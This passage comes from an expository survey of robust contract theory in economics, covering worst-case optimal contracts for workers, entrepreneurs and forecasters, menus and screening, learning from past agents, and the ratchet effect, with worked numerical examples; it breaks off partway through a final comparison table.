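Antić (2021), in *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, studies restrictions of this kind for an investor (the principal) who finances an entrepreneur (the agent). The investor knows a baseline distribution of profit that the entrepreneur can certainly achieve. She also knows a lower bound, a distribution G. Whatever action he takes, profit is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be under G. Antić fixes the return that the investor must be guaranteed and asks which contract is then best for the entrepreneur, given the actions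 actually available to him. This differs from looking for the contract with the highest guarantee.

He first shows that the investor's receipts should never fall as profit rises. If they did, the entrepreneur might have an action that avoids the profit levels at which the investor receives most and produces a higher profit at which she receives less. The large receipts would then add nothing to the investor's guarantee, so she can give them up, and the entrepreneur gains.

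If G allows actions that produce nothing, equity, a fixed share of profit, protects the investor best, for the reasons Carroll gave. If G is the same as the baseline, the worst case is the baseline, and many contracts secure the required return. Among these, debt is best for the entrepreneur, provided more effort always makes higher profits relatively more likely. Once he has paid the fixed sum, he keeps all further profit, so he has the most to gain from beating the baseline.

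Antić illustrates this with a project that can earn 0, 1/2 or 1. Effort e, between 0 and 1, costs the entrepreneur e²/2 and yields 1/2 with probability 2e/3 and 1 with probability e²/3. The investor requires a return of 1/48, or about 0.021.

| What the investor thinks possible | She receives from a profit of 1/2 | She receives from a profit of 1 | Entrepreneur's effort | Entrepreneur's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
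| Only the known technology | 0.033 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.145 |
| Zero profit at most 5/6 of the time | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| Anything | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.063 |

The top row is the textbook contract. It pays the investor only when the result is middling, so she would lose money if the entrepreneur had a better technology than she thought. The other two rows are debt and equity. The less she can rule out, the more of the upside she has to claim, and the less effort the entrepreneur makes.

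For bounds between the two extremes, Antić proposes participating preferred equity, under which the investor takes a fixed amount first and then a share of the rest. His result here is weaker than at the extremes. For any other contract, there is some technology with which the entrepreneur would prefer participating preferred equity, as long as the required return is low enough. He leaves open whether participating preferred equity is best for the technology the entrepreneur actually has.

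He predicts that investors will use equity in new industries, such as biotech start-ups, and debt in familiar ones, such as restaurants. He also cites Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that 40% of the venture capital funding rounds in their data involved participating preferred equity. That fits the theory, but it does not show whether the investors in those rounds had intermediate knowledge.

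### Agents who can gamble with their output

The debt contract in the running example relies on the agent being unable to gamble with his output. Suppose he can bet an output of 4, double or nothing, before the principal sees it. Under the debt contract, he earns nothing if output is 4 and earns 4 if it is 8, so he takes the bet. A free action that yields 4 half of the time then yields 8 a quarter of the time, which lowers the debt contract's guarantee from 2 to 1. The quarter share still guarantees 1.5, because a fair bet does not change average output.

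In the *Supplement to "A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models"*, Walton and Carroll (2022) study a principal who mainly worries that the agent will gamble. They weaken Richness to Spread-Richness, which lets Nature replace one distribution with another that has the same average only if the new one is a riskier version of the old. Together with Responsiveness, this implies that for any contract there is a concave one with at least as high a guarantee. Under a concave contract, each further unit of output adds no more to the agent's pay than the unit before it.

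Under the debt contract, an agent who has produced 4 can collect 2 on average by gambling, so the principal might as well pay him 2 for an output of 4. Raising pay in this way turns the contract into the half share. The same change works wherever pay rises faster at high outputs than at low ones.

A concave contract need not be linear and can, for example, cap the agent's pay. Suppose the principal pays 2 for an output of either 4 or 8 and nothing for an output of 0. Under full Richness, she has to fear that an agent who could produce 8 half the time and 0 otherwise would instead produce 4 every time, which gives the same average output but doubles her expected payment. Under Spread-Richness she need not fear this, because the steady output is less risky than the gamble. Walton and Carroll took the idea from Daniel Barron, George Georgiadis and Jeroen Swinkels, who found in 2020 that concave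 contracts are best for a principal with an ordinary prior if the agent can add noise to his output at no cost.

### A share of everything above a threshold

In Carroll's model, the agent chooses the whole distribution of output. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, let him choose only how hard to work. Output is his effort x plus a shock, which he sees before he decides. For example, a salesperson might know early in the month that a large customer has left. The principal knows the cost of effort, c(x), and that the shock is zero on average and never below −d. She knows nothing else about the shock's distribution, so it may be arbitrarily large.

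A fixed share gives the agent the same reason to work whatever the shock, and so gives the principal the same average profit under every distribution that she considers possible. Carroll and Meng call a contract with a constant effort level reliable. But a fixed share is an expensive way to be reliable, because it pays the agent more than the cost of his effort even when the shock is as bad as it can be. The principal can get the same effort for less by paying nothing below a threshold and a fixed share of whatever exceeds it. If she sets the share equal to the marginal cost of the effort she wants, and the threshold so that an agent with the worst shock just breaks even, she is guaranteed

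x − c(x) − d·c′(x).

Suppose effort costs x²/2 over the relevant range and d is 0.25. The best effort level is 0.75, and the principal gets it by paying the agent 75% of output above 0.125. This contract guarantees her 0.28, while the best contract that pays a share of output above −0.25, the lowest possible level, guarantees her 0.14.

Carroll and Meng show that no other contract guarantees more by finding one distribution of shocks under which none earns more. When the principal asks for more effort at a given shock, she also has to pay more to agents with larger shocks. Under an exponential distribution, this trade-off is the same at every shock, so she wants the same effort at each.

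If the principal also knows an upper limit on the shock, a contract under which effort varies with the shock is better than any reliable one. If the shock has no limit in either direction, no contract guarantees her a profit.

The best contract has the same shape in Rosenthal's example, where the principal does not know the agent's beliefs about the odds. It pays him all output above 80. Low effort yields 40 on average and output cannot exceed 160, so even an agent with the most favourable beliefs expects only 20 from it. High effort earns him 40 if he is sure that it will yield 120, and at least as much under other beliefs. Low effort costs him 0 and high effort costs him 20, so he nets 20 from either in this extreme case. The contract therefore keeps him from choosing low effort, and the principal is indifferent between the other two levels.

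That freedom is valuable only because medium effort costs the agent just 5. If it cost 8, the principal could get high effort from every type of agent by paying 30% of output, and she would keep 84. That is more than medium effort produces, and the linear contract would be the only optimal one.

A wider range of output restores the fixed share because it allows more awkward beliefs. If output can reach 250, the agent may think that moving from low to medium effort changes output only by turning 0 into 80 with probability 1/2, and that moving from medium to high effort changes it only by turning 0 into 120 with probability 1/3. His other chances, including a one-in-six chance of 240, stay the same. To get high effort, the principal then has to pay at least 45 for an output of 120, which leaves her 75 at most. Medium effort would leave her no more than 70. A 3/8 share earns her 75 whatever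 he believes, so no other contract can guarantee more. Since these beliefs limit every contract, she cannot gain from a lottery either.

### Learning from what the agent has done

The principal could infer a limit on unknown actions from experience instead of assuming one. Carroll's principal knows what honest work costs the agent, which an employer seldom observes. Antić and Georgiadis, in *Robust Contracts*, assume that she knows only that the agent can produce zero output at no cost, and which distribution of output he chose under each of a few earlier contracts. She considers every set of actions and costs under which those choices would have been best for him.

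If she has tried only one contract, she should keep it, however odd its shape. Suppose she has paid a half share and seen the output probabilities of honest work in the running example, which earns her 2. A change could go wrong in any of these ways:

- Under a share of 0.4, the work would pay the agent only 1.6 on average. It might cost him 1.8, in which case he would stop.
- Under a larger share, he might do exactly the same work for more money.
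- A contract that pays 1 for an output of 4 and 6 for an output of 8 would pay the same average of 2 for the work. But the work might cost him 2, and he might also have an action that costs 0.04 and yields 8 one time in a hundred. The half share gave him no reason to take this action. The new contract pays 0.06 for it, so he takes it, and she earns 0.02.

With data on two contracts, the principal can sometimes do better than with either. Suppose the old contract pays 1 for an output of 8 and nothing for 4, and the agent always produces 4. Under a trial contract that pays 2 for an output of 4 and 3.1 for 8, he produces 4 and 8 equally often. The principal earns 4 under the old contract and an average of 3.45 under the trial. The agent's choices imply that producing 4 and 8 equally often costs him between 0.5 and 0.55 more than always producing 4. Under the old contract, switching to the more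 productive action would raise his average pay by 0.5, so he would lose at most 0.05 overall.

She therefore has to add only a little to the old contract. Under that contract, she would keep 5.5 if he took the more productive action. Antić and Georgiadis derive a formula that applies Carroll's square-root rule to this amount. It gives him an extra share of √(0.05/5.5), or about 9.5%, of whatever the old contract leaves her. The new contract pays him about 0.38 for an output of 4 and 1.67 for 8, and guarantees her 4.5.

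However many contracts are known, the best contract is a mixture of them and one that pays the agent the whole output. That last contract is linear, so Carroll's reasoning about aligned interests still applies, as a correction to the existing scheme.

The correction may rarely be worth making. Antić and Georgiadis applied their method to an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Seven groups of about 540 people each faced a different scheme, ranging from no incentive to a bonus of 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points. Antić and Georgiadis treated every possible subset of the seven schemes as the set a principal had tried. In all 127 cases, the most profitable scheme in the subset also had the highest guarantee. They suggest that this explains why firms are reluctant to experiment with pay. The exercise ignores sampling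 error and differences between workers, and key-pressing leaves little room for the unforeseen actions that the theory is about.

### When the agent does not know the odds

In most of these models, the agent knows his own technology. Burkett and Rosenthal (2024), in *Statistical uncertainty and coarse contracts*, instead pair an ordinary principal with a risk-averse agent who is unsure of the odds. He ranks one option above another only if it is better under every set of odds he considers possible. When his uncertainty is large, the best contract generally has only two levels of pay. It becomes more detailed as he becomes more certain, and when his uncertainty is small, it distinguishes between all the possible results, as in the textbook. Burkett and Rosenthal suggest thinking of his uncertainty as what remains after everyone has seen a sample of past output.

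A variant of the running example shows why coarse pay can be best. Suppose the agent is sure that work succeeds three quarters of the time but doesn't know how often success means 4 rather than 8. To be sure of motivating him, the principal must allow for the possibility that success always brings the lower payment. Paying more for one outcome than the other would cost her money without adding to this minimum incentive, so she pays the same for both.

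### Assumptions and contract shapes

The table lists each restriction and the contract that follows from it. In Antić's models, the best contract is the one the entrepreneur prefers among those that guarantee the investor her return.

| Assumption | Best contract | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any unknown action is possible | Fixed share of output | Carroll |
| No action is worse than the known baseline | Debt: the agent keeps everything above a fixed sum | Antić |
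| The lower bound lies between zero output and the baseline | For some technologies, a fixed sum to the investor and then a split of the rest | Antić |
| The agent can always make output riskier | Concave | Walton and Carroll |
| The agent sees a mean-zero shock, bounded only below, before he works | Fixed share above a threshold | Carroll and Meng |
| Average outputs are known, but not the agent's beliefs about the odds | Fixed share above a threshold, or of all output if the range is wide | Rosenthal |
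| The principal has seen the agent's response to one contract | The same contract | Antić and Georgiadis |
| She has seen his responses to several contracts | A mixture of those contracts and the whole output, or the best of them unchanged | Antić and Georgiadis |
| A risk-averse agent is very unsure of the odds | Two levels of pay | Burkett and Rosenthal |

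## How should an expert be paid to find things out when his research methods are unknown?

A market researcher, weather forecaster or football scout produces information rather than output, and what the principal earns depends on the decision she makes with it. She may know of one study he could carry out but not what cheaper, cruder methods he has. Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, applies the max-min rule to this problem. The best contract again pays a share of a payoff, but not always the payoff the principal receives.

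### Experiments as actions

The principal chooses a decision d from a set D and earns u(d, ω) if the state of the world is ω. Neither she nor the expert can influence the state. Both start with the same prior (a probability for each state), and both learn the true state after she decides.

An experiment consists of a nonnegative cost to the expert and a probability distribution over posteriors, the beliefs he might hold after seeing the results. The posteriors must average to the prior. For example, if two states are equally likely, a study that always identifies the true one leaves him certain of each state half the time.

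The expert cannot prove what he found, so the principal can base his pay only on what he reports and what then happens. A contract w(r, ω) sets a payment, never below zero, for each report r and state ω. The principal knows some of the experiments the expert can run and treats any others as possible. Her profit is the payoff from her decision minus the payment.

### A bonus for the right advice

Suppose a shop has to stock either coats or raincoats for a winter that is equally likely to be cold or wet. The right stock earns 16 and the wrong stock earns nothing, so the owner can expect 8 by guessing. She knows a forecaster could find out for certain which winter is coming, at a cost to him of 1. She considers paying him a bonus if his advice is right.

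| Bonus for right advice | Least accuracy he may settle for | Owner's guarantee | Owner's profit if the study is his only method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 67% | 8.67 | 13 |
| 4 | 75% | 9 | 12 |
| 6 | 83% | 8.33 | 10 |

With a bonus of 4, the expert keeps 3 after the cost of the study. He will switch to a free method only if it is right more than three quarters of the time, so the principal still earns 16 − 4 = 12 in at least three quarters of winters, or at least 9 on average. The bonus is a quarter of what the right stock earns. Carroll's square-root rule gives the same share for work that yields 16 at a cost of 1.

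The bonus of 2 is the smallest that can get the expert to do the study when the principal knows all his methods. But it guarantees her less than not hiring him would, because he can earn as much by tossing a coin as by doing the study, and she would have to pay him for the coin toss.

An idle worker in the running example produced nothing and earned nothing, but a forecaster who does no research is still right half the time. The owner therefore has to share with him the 8 she could have earned alone. If the study cost 2, hiring him would guarantee her at most about 6.7, so she should guess on her own, even though the study would raise her expected payoff by 8. Limited liability again causes the loss, because without it she could sell the forecaster the shop's winter earnings.

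### Paying for a decision that she may not take

In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Carroll describes the best contract for problems with any finite number of states. The principal picks a subset D′ of her decisions. The expert tells her which decision in D is best, given what he has learned, and also which decision in D′ is best. She takes the first, and once the state is public she pays him according to what the second would have earned:

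w(d′, ω) = α · u(d′, ω) + β(ω).

The term β(ω) is a positive or negative amount that depends only on the state. In Carroll's example, there is a state in which every decision earns at least 100, and in that state the principal pays a third of what she earns above 100. This saves her money without weakening the expert's incentives, because nothing he does can make the state more or less likely. She can keep lowering β(ω) until the worst decision in D′ for that state pays him zero.

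The 2019 article calls this a restricted-investment contract and shows that it is optimal "under quite general conditions". The expert receives a share of a decision's payoff. The principal excludes some decisions from the formula for his pay, but she can still act on all of them.

To see why this helps, suppose the shop could also place a double order of coats, which earns 18 in a cold winter and loses 20 in a wet one.

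| Decision | Cold winter | Wet winter |
|---|---|---|
| Coats | 16 | 0 |
| Raincoats | 0 | 16 |
| Double order of coats | 18 | −20 |

If the double order counts towards the forecaster's pay, his share α of its profit in a wet winter would be −20α. Payments cannot go below zero, so the owner has to add 20α to his pay in every wet winter, even when he recommended raincoats. This costs her 10α on average. Including the double order makes the study only slightly more attractive to him, because the study then raises his pay by 9α instead of 8α. Her best guarantee with all three decisions in the formula is about 7.6, at a share of 19%, which is worse than guessing.

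If she leaves the double order out of the formula, the bonus for right advice is again 4 and her guarantee is again 9. Every other selection of decisions guarantees her 8 or less. She can still place the double order when the forecaster is at least 91% sure of a cold winter, the point at which it becomes better than the ordinary order. If he does the study, she earns 17 on average and pays him 4, so she keeps 13 instead of 12.

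A weakness of this arrangement is that the forecaster's pay is the same whether he recommends an ordinary order or a double one, so he has no reason to lie, but no reason to be careful either. The contract relies on the convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal would like.

The support-line argument for ordinary output helps explain the form of the contract. Let V(x) be the most the principal can expect to earn when the expert's belief is x, and T(x) his expected pay at that belief. For a contract with a worthwhile guarantee, there is a number κ(ω) for each state and a non-negative number λ such that, at every belief,

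V(x) − T(x) ≥ κ(x) + λT(x),

where κ(x) is the average of the κ(ω) under that belief. There was only one κ in the case of output. Here each state can have its own, because beliefs always average to the prior and κ(x) therefore averages to the same amount under every experiment.

As before, the principal can raise pay until the inequality holds with equality. Decision d then pays (u(d, ω) − κ(ω))/(1 + λ), which is a share of the payoff plus a term that depends only on the state. The formula may give a negative payment for some decisions, as it would for the double order, and she has to leave those out or blend them with safer ones.

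### When the principal knows the expert's methods

The classical version of this problem assumes that both parties know every experiment and what it costs. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, Zermeño Vallés (2012) studies it with two states and an expert who cannot lose more than a fixed sum. The contract is a menu. After his research, the expert picks an option that specifies both the decision and how his pay will depend on what happens.

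Zermeño Vallés shows that such a menu needs only three ways of paying the expert if more effort always brings better information, with diminishing returns. Two are bets on the state and the third is a fixed sum. If every decision reveals the state afterwards, the two bets are enough.

A menu also lets the principal separate the expert's pay from her decision. In one of the thesis's examples, a gambler hires an expert to advise him on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. The best menu typically includes an option in which the expert has the gambler bet on one team but is paid only if the other wins. This option can make sense because the gambler should bet on a team that will probably lose if the odds are good enough, while the most effective way to reward research may be to pay the expert for naming the likelier winner.

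This separation becomes dangerous when the expert may have other methods. Suppose the shop now earns 48 from coats in a cold winter, 24 from raincoats in a wet one, and nothing from the wrong stock. The owner should order coats unless the chance of a cold winter is below a third. If the study is the forecaster's only method, she can pay him 2 for naming the winter correctly. She then earns 34 on average, compared with 24 if she orders coats without advice.

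Suppose he also has a free method that revises the chance of a cold winter to either 40% or 60%. It is useless to her, since she would order coats in both cases. But it lets him predict the winter correctly 60% of the time, which earns him 1.2, while the study would leave him only 1. He therefore uses the free method, and she earns 24 − 1.2 = 22.8.

Paying the expert a sixth of the payoff from the stock he recommends would not reward him for useless information. He would earn 4 on average with the free method and 5 after costs with the study, so he would prefer the study. This share guarantees the owner at least 25 on average.

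### When nobody learns the state

Carroll's contract requires the principal to work out what she would have earned from a decision she did not take. In the shop she can do this by looking at the weather. She often can't do it for an investment project, because if she turns the project down, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

In Zermeño Vallés's analysis of that case, the principal has to pay the expert a fixed sum when she turns the project down, which limits how strongly she can reward research. She can then benefit from committing to undertake the project in some cases where it looks slightly unprofitable, because the result shows whether the expert was right. The best contract may lead her to undertake the project too often, but never too rarely.

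*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) covers an intermediate case, in which the principal has noisy evidence about the state from her own experiment. She pays the expert based on the result of that experiment and what he claims to have learned. She also specifies which experiment he should run, so the contract does not address unknown methods.

Other recent papers also assume that the principal knows the expert's research methods, but they change what the expert chooses. In *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022), the agent both gathers information and acts on it, and the principal looks for the cheapest menu that makes him follow a given plan. In *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2024), the agent chooses how precise to make his signal about a continuous state. The principal sees neither the signal nor its precision but can make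 the agent's pay depend on the state.

### Experts of unknown quality

A principal may know roughly how an expert works without knowing how good he is. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, Osband (1989) considers a forecaster who can make his forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision. The planner who hires him cannot verify that cost or the precision. She wants to minimise the sum of his pay and her losses from a poor forecast.

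When the principal doesn't know how skilled a forecaster is at a familiar kind of task, he can offer several contracts so that good and bad forecasters choose different ones. He can also make forecasters compete, which Osband finds tends to be much more valuable. Carroll's problem is different because the principal may not be able to describe the task at all.

The expert may also be a charlatan who knows nothing. He could still earn an average of 2 from the forecaster's bonus of 4 by tossing a coin. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) combines the problem of exposing charlatans with that of getting a competent expert to acquire information, and studies contracts with a lump-sum payment and a penalty. In Carroll's setting, limited liability means that the penalty cannot exceed the lump sum.

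### Guarantees without any known experiment

Carroll's principal must know the cost and results of at least one useful experiment. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) drops this requirement. Its principal doesn't know what research is possible or what it costs, and she observes only the outcome of her decision. The paper looks for the contract with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between her expected profit and what she could have earned if she knew the experts' options and controlled their choices.

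With one expert, the unique answer is to give him half of the principal's gain or loss relative to what she would expect from her best uninformed decision. In the original shop example, the owner expects 8 without advice. Right advice gains her 8, so the forecaster receives 4, and wrong advice loses her 8, so he pays 4.

Her regret is then at most 4. It is 4 if the study is free, because she still pays him 4 on average. It is almost 4 if the study costs him slightly more than 4, because he does not do it and she loses a net gain of almost 4. A larger share would increase her regret in the first case, and a smaller share would increase it in the second.

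This contract removes the reward for guessing, since a forecaster who tosses a coin now earns nothing on average. But the forecaster must be able to pay when his advice is wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their linear contracts cannot be used under limited liability, except where the principal can always opt out for a payoff of zero. They also note that a share rewards the expert only for a good decision, so it gives him no incentive to forecast the outcome accurately as well.

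With n experts, each should receive 1/(n + 1) of the gain. Two experts get a third each, and the principal's regret can be as high as two thirds of the value of the best available information. She can do better if she knows that both experts have access to the same research at the same cost, and that each part of it is either redundant or worthless without the rest. One expert should then get 40% and the other 20%, even though they are identical, and her regret is at most 60% of that value. The second share can be smaller because research that needs both experts costs twice as much, so she loses less if it does not happen.

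*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) studies a stricter kind of guarantee. A principal pays an agent to run a noisy experiment and wants a guarantee, expressed as a number λ between 0 and 1, that is the same for every experiment he might have. Any contract with a positive λ must make him experiment exactly when this is socially efficient, so he must be indifferent about experimenting when it is only just efficient.

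The forecaster's bonus of 4 would not meet that condition, because he would refuse the study if it cost 3, even though it is worth 8 to the shop. In some cases no contract achieves a positive λ. The principal can then compare contracts by the profit they bring for each possible experiment, or require the guarantee to hold only for experiments whose expected surplus exceeds a threshold.

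## Can the principal find out what the agent can do?

The agent knows everything he can do, so the principal could ask him. If she repeatedly hires people for similar work, she could also watch what they do.

### What she would gain from knowing

Suppose the agent in the running example has a free action that yields 2.1 on average. Under the half share he takes it, and he and the principal each get 1.05. If she had known about the action, she could have paid him nothing and kept the whole 2.1, since an indifferent agent does what she prefers.

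Carroll shows that this holds generally (his Proposition 1). Whenever the best single contract pays a positive share, a principal who learned the technology before choosing a contract could guarantee herself strictly more. His proof looks at the action the agent would take under that contract. In the example:

- If the action costs the agent at least 0.5, his pay has to cover this cost and still leave him the 1 he could earn by working. He therefore gets at least 1.5, and under a half share so does she.
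- If it costs less than 0.5, it must be productive for its cost, since he prefers it to honest work. Once she knows about it, the square-root rule guarantees her at least 1.05.

These bounds are crude. The exact figure is 1.53, the same as for the best lottery over shares. That lottery earns at least 1.53 on average under every technology, so for each technology some share must earn at least that much. There is also a technology under which no contract earns more than 1.53, even if the principal knows the technology.

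### Why a menu does not make the agent tell her

The principal could try to learn the technology by screening, which here means offering several contracts and letting the agent choose.

In the example, the principal might offer the half share alongside a flat wage, hoping that an agent with the free action will take the wage and produce 2.1. But he can earn 1.05 from the half share, so the wage has to be at least 1.05, which leaves her no better off. An agent who can only work or do nothing would also take the wage, because working under the half share earns him only 1. He would produce nothing, and she would lose 1.05.

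Carroll proves in Theorem 4 that no menu of contracts has a higher guarantee than the best single contract. For any menu, if w₀ is the contract the agent would choose when he has only the known actions, then offering w₀ alone guarantees at least as much as offering the whole menu.

Let w₀ be the contract on the menu that an agent with only the known actions would choose, and suppose that w₀ alone guaranteed the principal less than the menu does. Then there would be some unknown action that the agent strictly prefers to the known ones under w₀, and that leaves the principal with less than the menu's guarantee. Consider an agent who has this action as well as the known ones and who chooses from the menu. He can get more from the new action under w₀ than from any known action under any contract on the menu, so he will use the new action whichever contract he picks. He will also pick a contract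 that pays him at least as much for it as w₀ does. The principal therefore gets no more from him than she would under w₀, which is less than the menu was supposed to guarantee.

The argument uses revealed preference, meaning it relies only on the agent's own choices. An agent with a hidden option can always behave as if he did not have it, so the principal must pay him at least what he could earn that way.

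### Menus that include lotteries

Carroll left open whether a menu might help if it could include random contracts. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) gives some reason to think so, although it does not judge contracts by their worst case. It shows that a menu of fixed linear contracts is no better than a single one, but a menu of random linear contracts can be better.

Every agent prefers a larger fixed share to a smaller one, so the principal learns nothing by offering a choice between fixed shares. But agents may differ on whether they prefer a lottery over shares to a fixed share. Suppose the principal offers either a fixed share of 0.5 or a lottery that gives a share of 0.1 or 0.8 with equal probability. An agent who can only do the known work expects 1 from the fixed share and 1.1 from the lottery, because he can idle if he draws 0.1, so he would choose the lottery. An agent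 whose only productive action is free and yields 1 expects 0.5 from the fixed share and 0.45 from the lottery, so he would choose the fixed share.

Kambhampati and colleagues settle Carroll's question for a principal who judges contracts by the worst case. Screening cannot raise her guarantee, even with lotteries on the menu, because the worst-case technology they identify limits what she earns from every contract the agent could end up with. If she already uses the best lottery, learning the technology would not improve her worst case either, although she might gain a lot in other cases.

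### Checking one agent's report against another's

A single agent can leave an action out of his report without being caught, but if several agents share the same technology, the principal can compare their reports. Kambhampati describes a simple scheme in which each agent reports the technology. If the reports agree, the principal offers the contract that is best for the technology they describe, and if they disagree, she pays everyone zero. An agent who expects the others to tell the truth cannot gain by lying.

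The same scheme also has an equilibrium in which the agents lie. Suppose two agents work independently, and each has a free action that produces 4 a little over half of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.1. If both report it, the principal can pay each of them 4 for an output of 8 and nothing for any other output. This just covers the cost of the costly work and pays nothing for the free action, so she keeps 3 from each. If both leave it out, she might offer each of them a quarter share, which is also a best contract for the known actions. They would then take the free action and earn about 0.53 each. Neither would gain by reporting it alone, because the reports would not match.

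The model rules this out by assuming that agents play the equilibrium the principal likes best. Kambhampati notes that under a less favourable assumption, the principal would need a more complicated mechanism with several stages. He and others who study robust contracts set such mechanisms aside for a different reason. Their principal wants one contract that she can keep as the agents' circumstances change, and she would not have that under a scheme that sets a new contract for each report.

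### Watching successive agents

*Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu 2022) studies a principal who learns by observation. She hires a new agent each period, as someone might hire workers with similar training from an online platform. After each period, she sees which action the agent chose, including its cost and the probability of each output, and can use this when she writes the next contract.

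Liu concedes that this is a strong assumption, since nobody can see a probability distribution directly. He suggests thinking of a period as a stretch of time in which the agent repeats the same action under a fixed contract, so the principal can gradually work out what that action is. She still cannot write the action into a contract, perhaps because it is too complex to describe or the law forbids it.

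In every period she takes the worst case over all the technologies that her observations have not ruled out, and she anticipates doing the same later. What an observation tells her depends on how the agents' technologies are related. Liu considers three possibilities:

- Under independent technology, each agent may have entirely different unknown actions.
- Under advancing technology, every action that one agent had is available to the next, but new actions may appear.
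- Under constant technology, all the agents have the same actions.

With independent technology, the principal learns nothing useful, so she offers Carroll's contract every time.

When technology advances, an observed action becomes known, but an action that nobody took may still appear later. Liu proves that a linear contract is best in every period, whatever contracts came before. His proof adapts Maestri's single-period argument, which pairs each new action that tempts the agent under a share of output with a diluted version of the known work that tempts him under the contract the share replaces. The two actions have the same average output and cost, which are all that matter under the square-root rule, so discovering either would be equally useful for later periods.

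If the technology is constant, the principal also learns from the actions an agent passed up, because none of them would have left him better off under that contract. Suppose the first agent does honest work under the half share, which earns him 1. Then any available action that yields m on average must cost at least m/2 − 1, since otherwise he would have preferred it. Offering the half share again therefore guarantees the principal 2 instead of 1.

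### Two periods in the running example

Liu solves the case of two periods and one known productive action exactly. For the running example, with both periods counting equally, his formulas give these results:

| Technology | Best share in the first period | Guarantee over both periods | Guarantee if the first share is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Advancing | 0.55 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
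| Constant | 0.46 | 2.59 | 2.58 |

Most of the gain comes from observing the first agent. Adjusting the first contract to make that observation more useful adds very little.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose technology is advancing and the principal starts with a half share. The free action that yields just over 2 is no longer the worst case. It would leave her about 1 in the first period, but having seen it, she could pay the next agent almost nothing and keep about 2, for a total of 3. An action that costs the agent something can leave her with less, because it is less valuable to discover. The worst one yields 2.41 at a cost of 0.21 and leaves her 1.21 in each period.

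Raising the first-period share to 0.55 makes it harder for Nature to tempt the agent with an action that is not worth discovering. The best first-period share is highest when the two periods count equally. It returns to 1/2 when the second period matters far more than the first, because Nature then mainly tries to make the discovery worthless. In the limit, the new action is almost identical to honest work, and exploring adds nothing to the principal's guarantee.

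If the technology stays the same in both periods, the principal should offer the first agent a smaller share of the output. If that agent takes an action he only slightly prefers to honest work, the principal learns that no action is much better for him than honest work under that contract. By making the contract slightly more generous in the second period, she can guarantee herself almost as much as honest work would have earned her under the first contract. That amount is larger if she kept more of the output in the first period.

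The worst case then becomes one in which the agent prefers the new action by a wider margin. If the principal offers the best first share, 0.46, the worst action yields 2.17 at a cost of 0.08 and leaves her 1.18. She can then raise the share to 0.56 to encourage honest work, or lower it to 0.19 to aim for the action she has just seen. Either choice guarantees her 1.41.

The best first share falls further as the second period counts for more, reaching 0.43 when the second period has twice the weight of the first, and stays there for any greater weight. From that point on, the principal is guaranteed 1.31 for each unit of weight, compared with 1 if she could not learn.

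### When a nonlinear contract becomes the best one

Under constant technology, the best contract can depend on earlier contracts. Suppose the principal started with the bonus of 8 for an output of 8, and the agent worked. This was risky because the bonus guaranteed her nothing in the first period. But since he worked, he cannot have had the free gamble that made the bonus risky, so she is sure of 2 if she offers it again.

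The half share, which would have been safer at the start, now guarantees her only 1, because the agent might have a free action that yields 4 a little over half of the time. She cannot tell from his behaviour under the bonus whether he has such an action, because the bonus pays nothing for an output of 4.

In general, Liu shows that the best contract in the final period is one of the following:

- an earlier contract, unchanged;
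- an earlier contract plus a share of whatever it leaves the principal;
- the linear contract that Carroll's rule gives for all the actions she now knows.

This resembles Antić and Georgiadis's result for a principal who has data on earlier contracts. But Liu's principal also knows the costs of the observed actions and chooses which contracts to learn from.

Before the final period, the principal can do no better than mixing her earlier contracts with a share of output. At the start she has no earlier contracts, so a linear one is best. Any mixture of linear contracts is also linear, so she never has a reason to use a nonlinear one. Walton and Carroll's theorem does not cover this case, because their Richness condition fails once her observations have ruled out some actions.

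Liu only considers policies that do not randomise. Since a lottery over shares helps in a single period, it could presumably help here too.

### What the agent would rather keep to himself

Each of Liu's agents works for one period and cares only about his pay in that period, so unlike an agent who expects to be rehired, he has no reason to hide anything.

Suppose the same agent works for two periods, his technology is constant, and the principal starts with a half share. She follows Liu's recommendation for responding to what she observes, without considering that the agent might be misleading her. The agent has a method that gives the same results as honest work but costs him 0.2 instead of 1.

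If the agent uses the easier method at once, he earns 1.8 in the first period. The principal then lowers his share to 0.22, which earns him 0.69 in the second, for a total of 2.49. If he works the hard way at first, he earns 1. She offers the half share again, he switches to the easier method, and he earns 1.8, for a total of 2.8. He therefore hides the easier method at first, though it would have been useful to her too. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results lead to harsher terms.

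The same reasoning applies to an action that harms her. Suppose the agent's hidden option is instead the free action that yields 2.1. If he used it in both periods, he would earn 1.05 and then almost nothing, because once she has seen it she has no reason to pay him. If he works first and then uses the free action, he earns 1 and then 1.05. The principal concludes from his work that the half share now guarantees her 2, but she gets only 1.05, because her inference is valid only if the agent has nothing to gain by misleading her.

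She could remove his reason to hide these options by promising to keep the half share for both periods, but then she could not use what she learned.

The agent sometimes wants the principal to know what he can do. Suppose he can also produce 6.25 on average at a cost of 2.2. If the principal knew this, Carroll's rule would raise his share from 0.5 to 0.59, and he would earn 1.51 instead of 1. Her guarantee would also rise slightly. But an agent without this action would make the same claim, because a share of 0.59 would earn him 1.37 from ordinary work. Without some proof, the principal has no reason to believe the claim.

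## Is the worst case the right standard, compared with regret or a prior?

In the running example, the half share is the best fixed share if the principal cares only about the lowest profit she might earn. It looks less attractive if she also cares about what she is likely to earn. The table compares three shares when the agent has one action besides the known ones. The last column shows what she would earn if she knew about this extra action and chose the best contract for it. In the second, third and fourth rows, the extra action yields either 4 or nothing.

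| Extra action | 25% share | 40% share | 50% share | If she knew |
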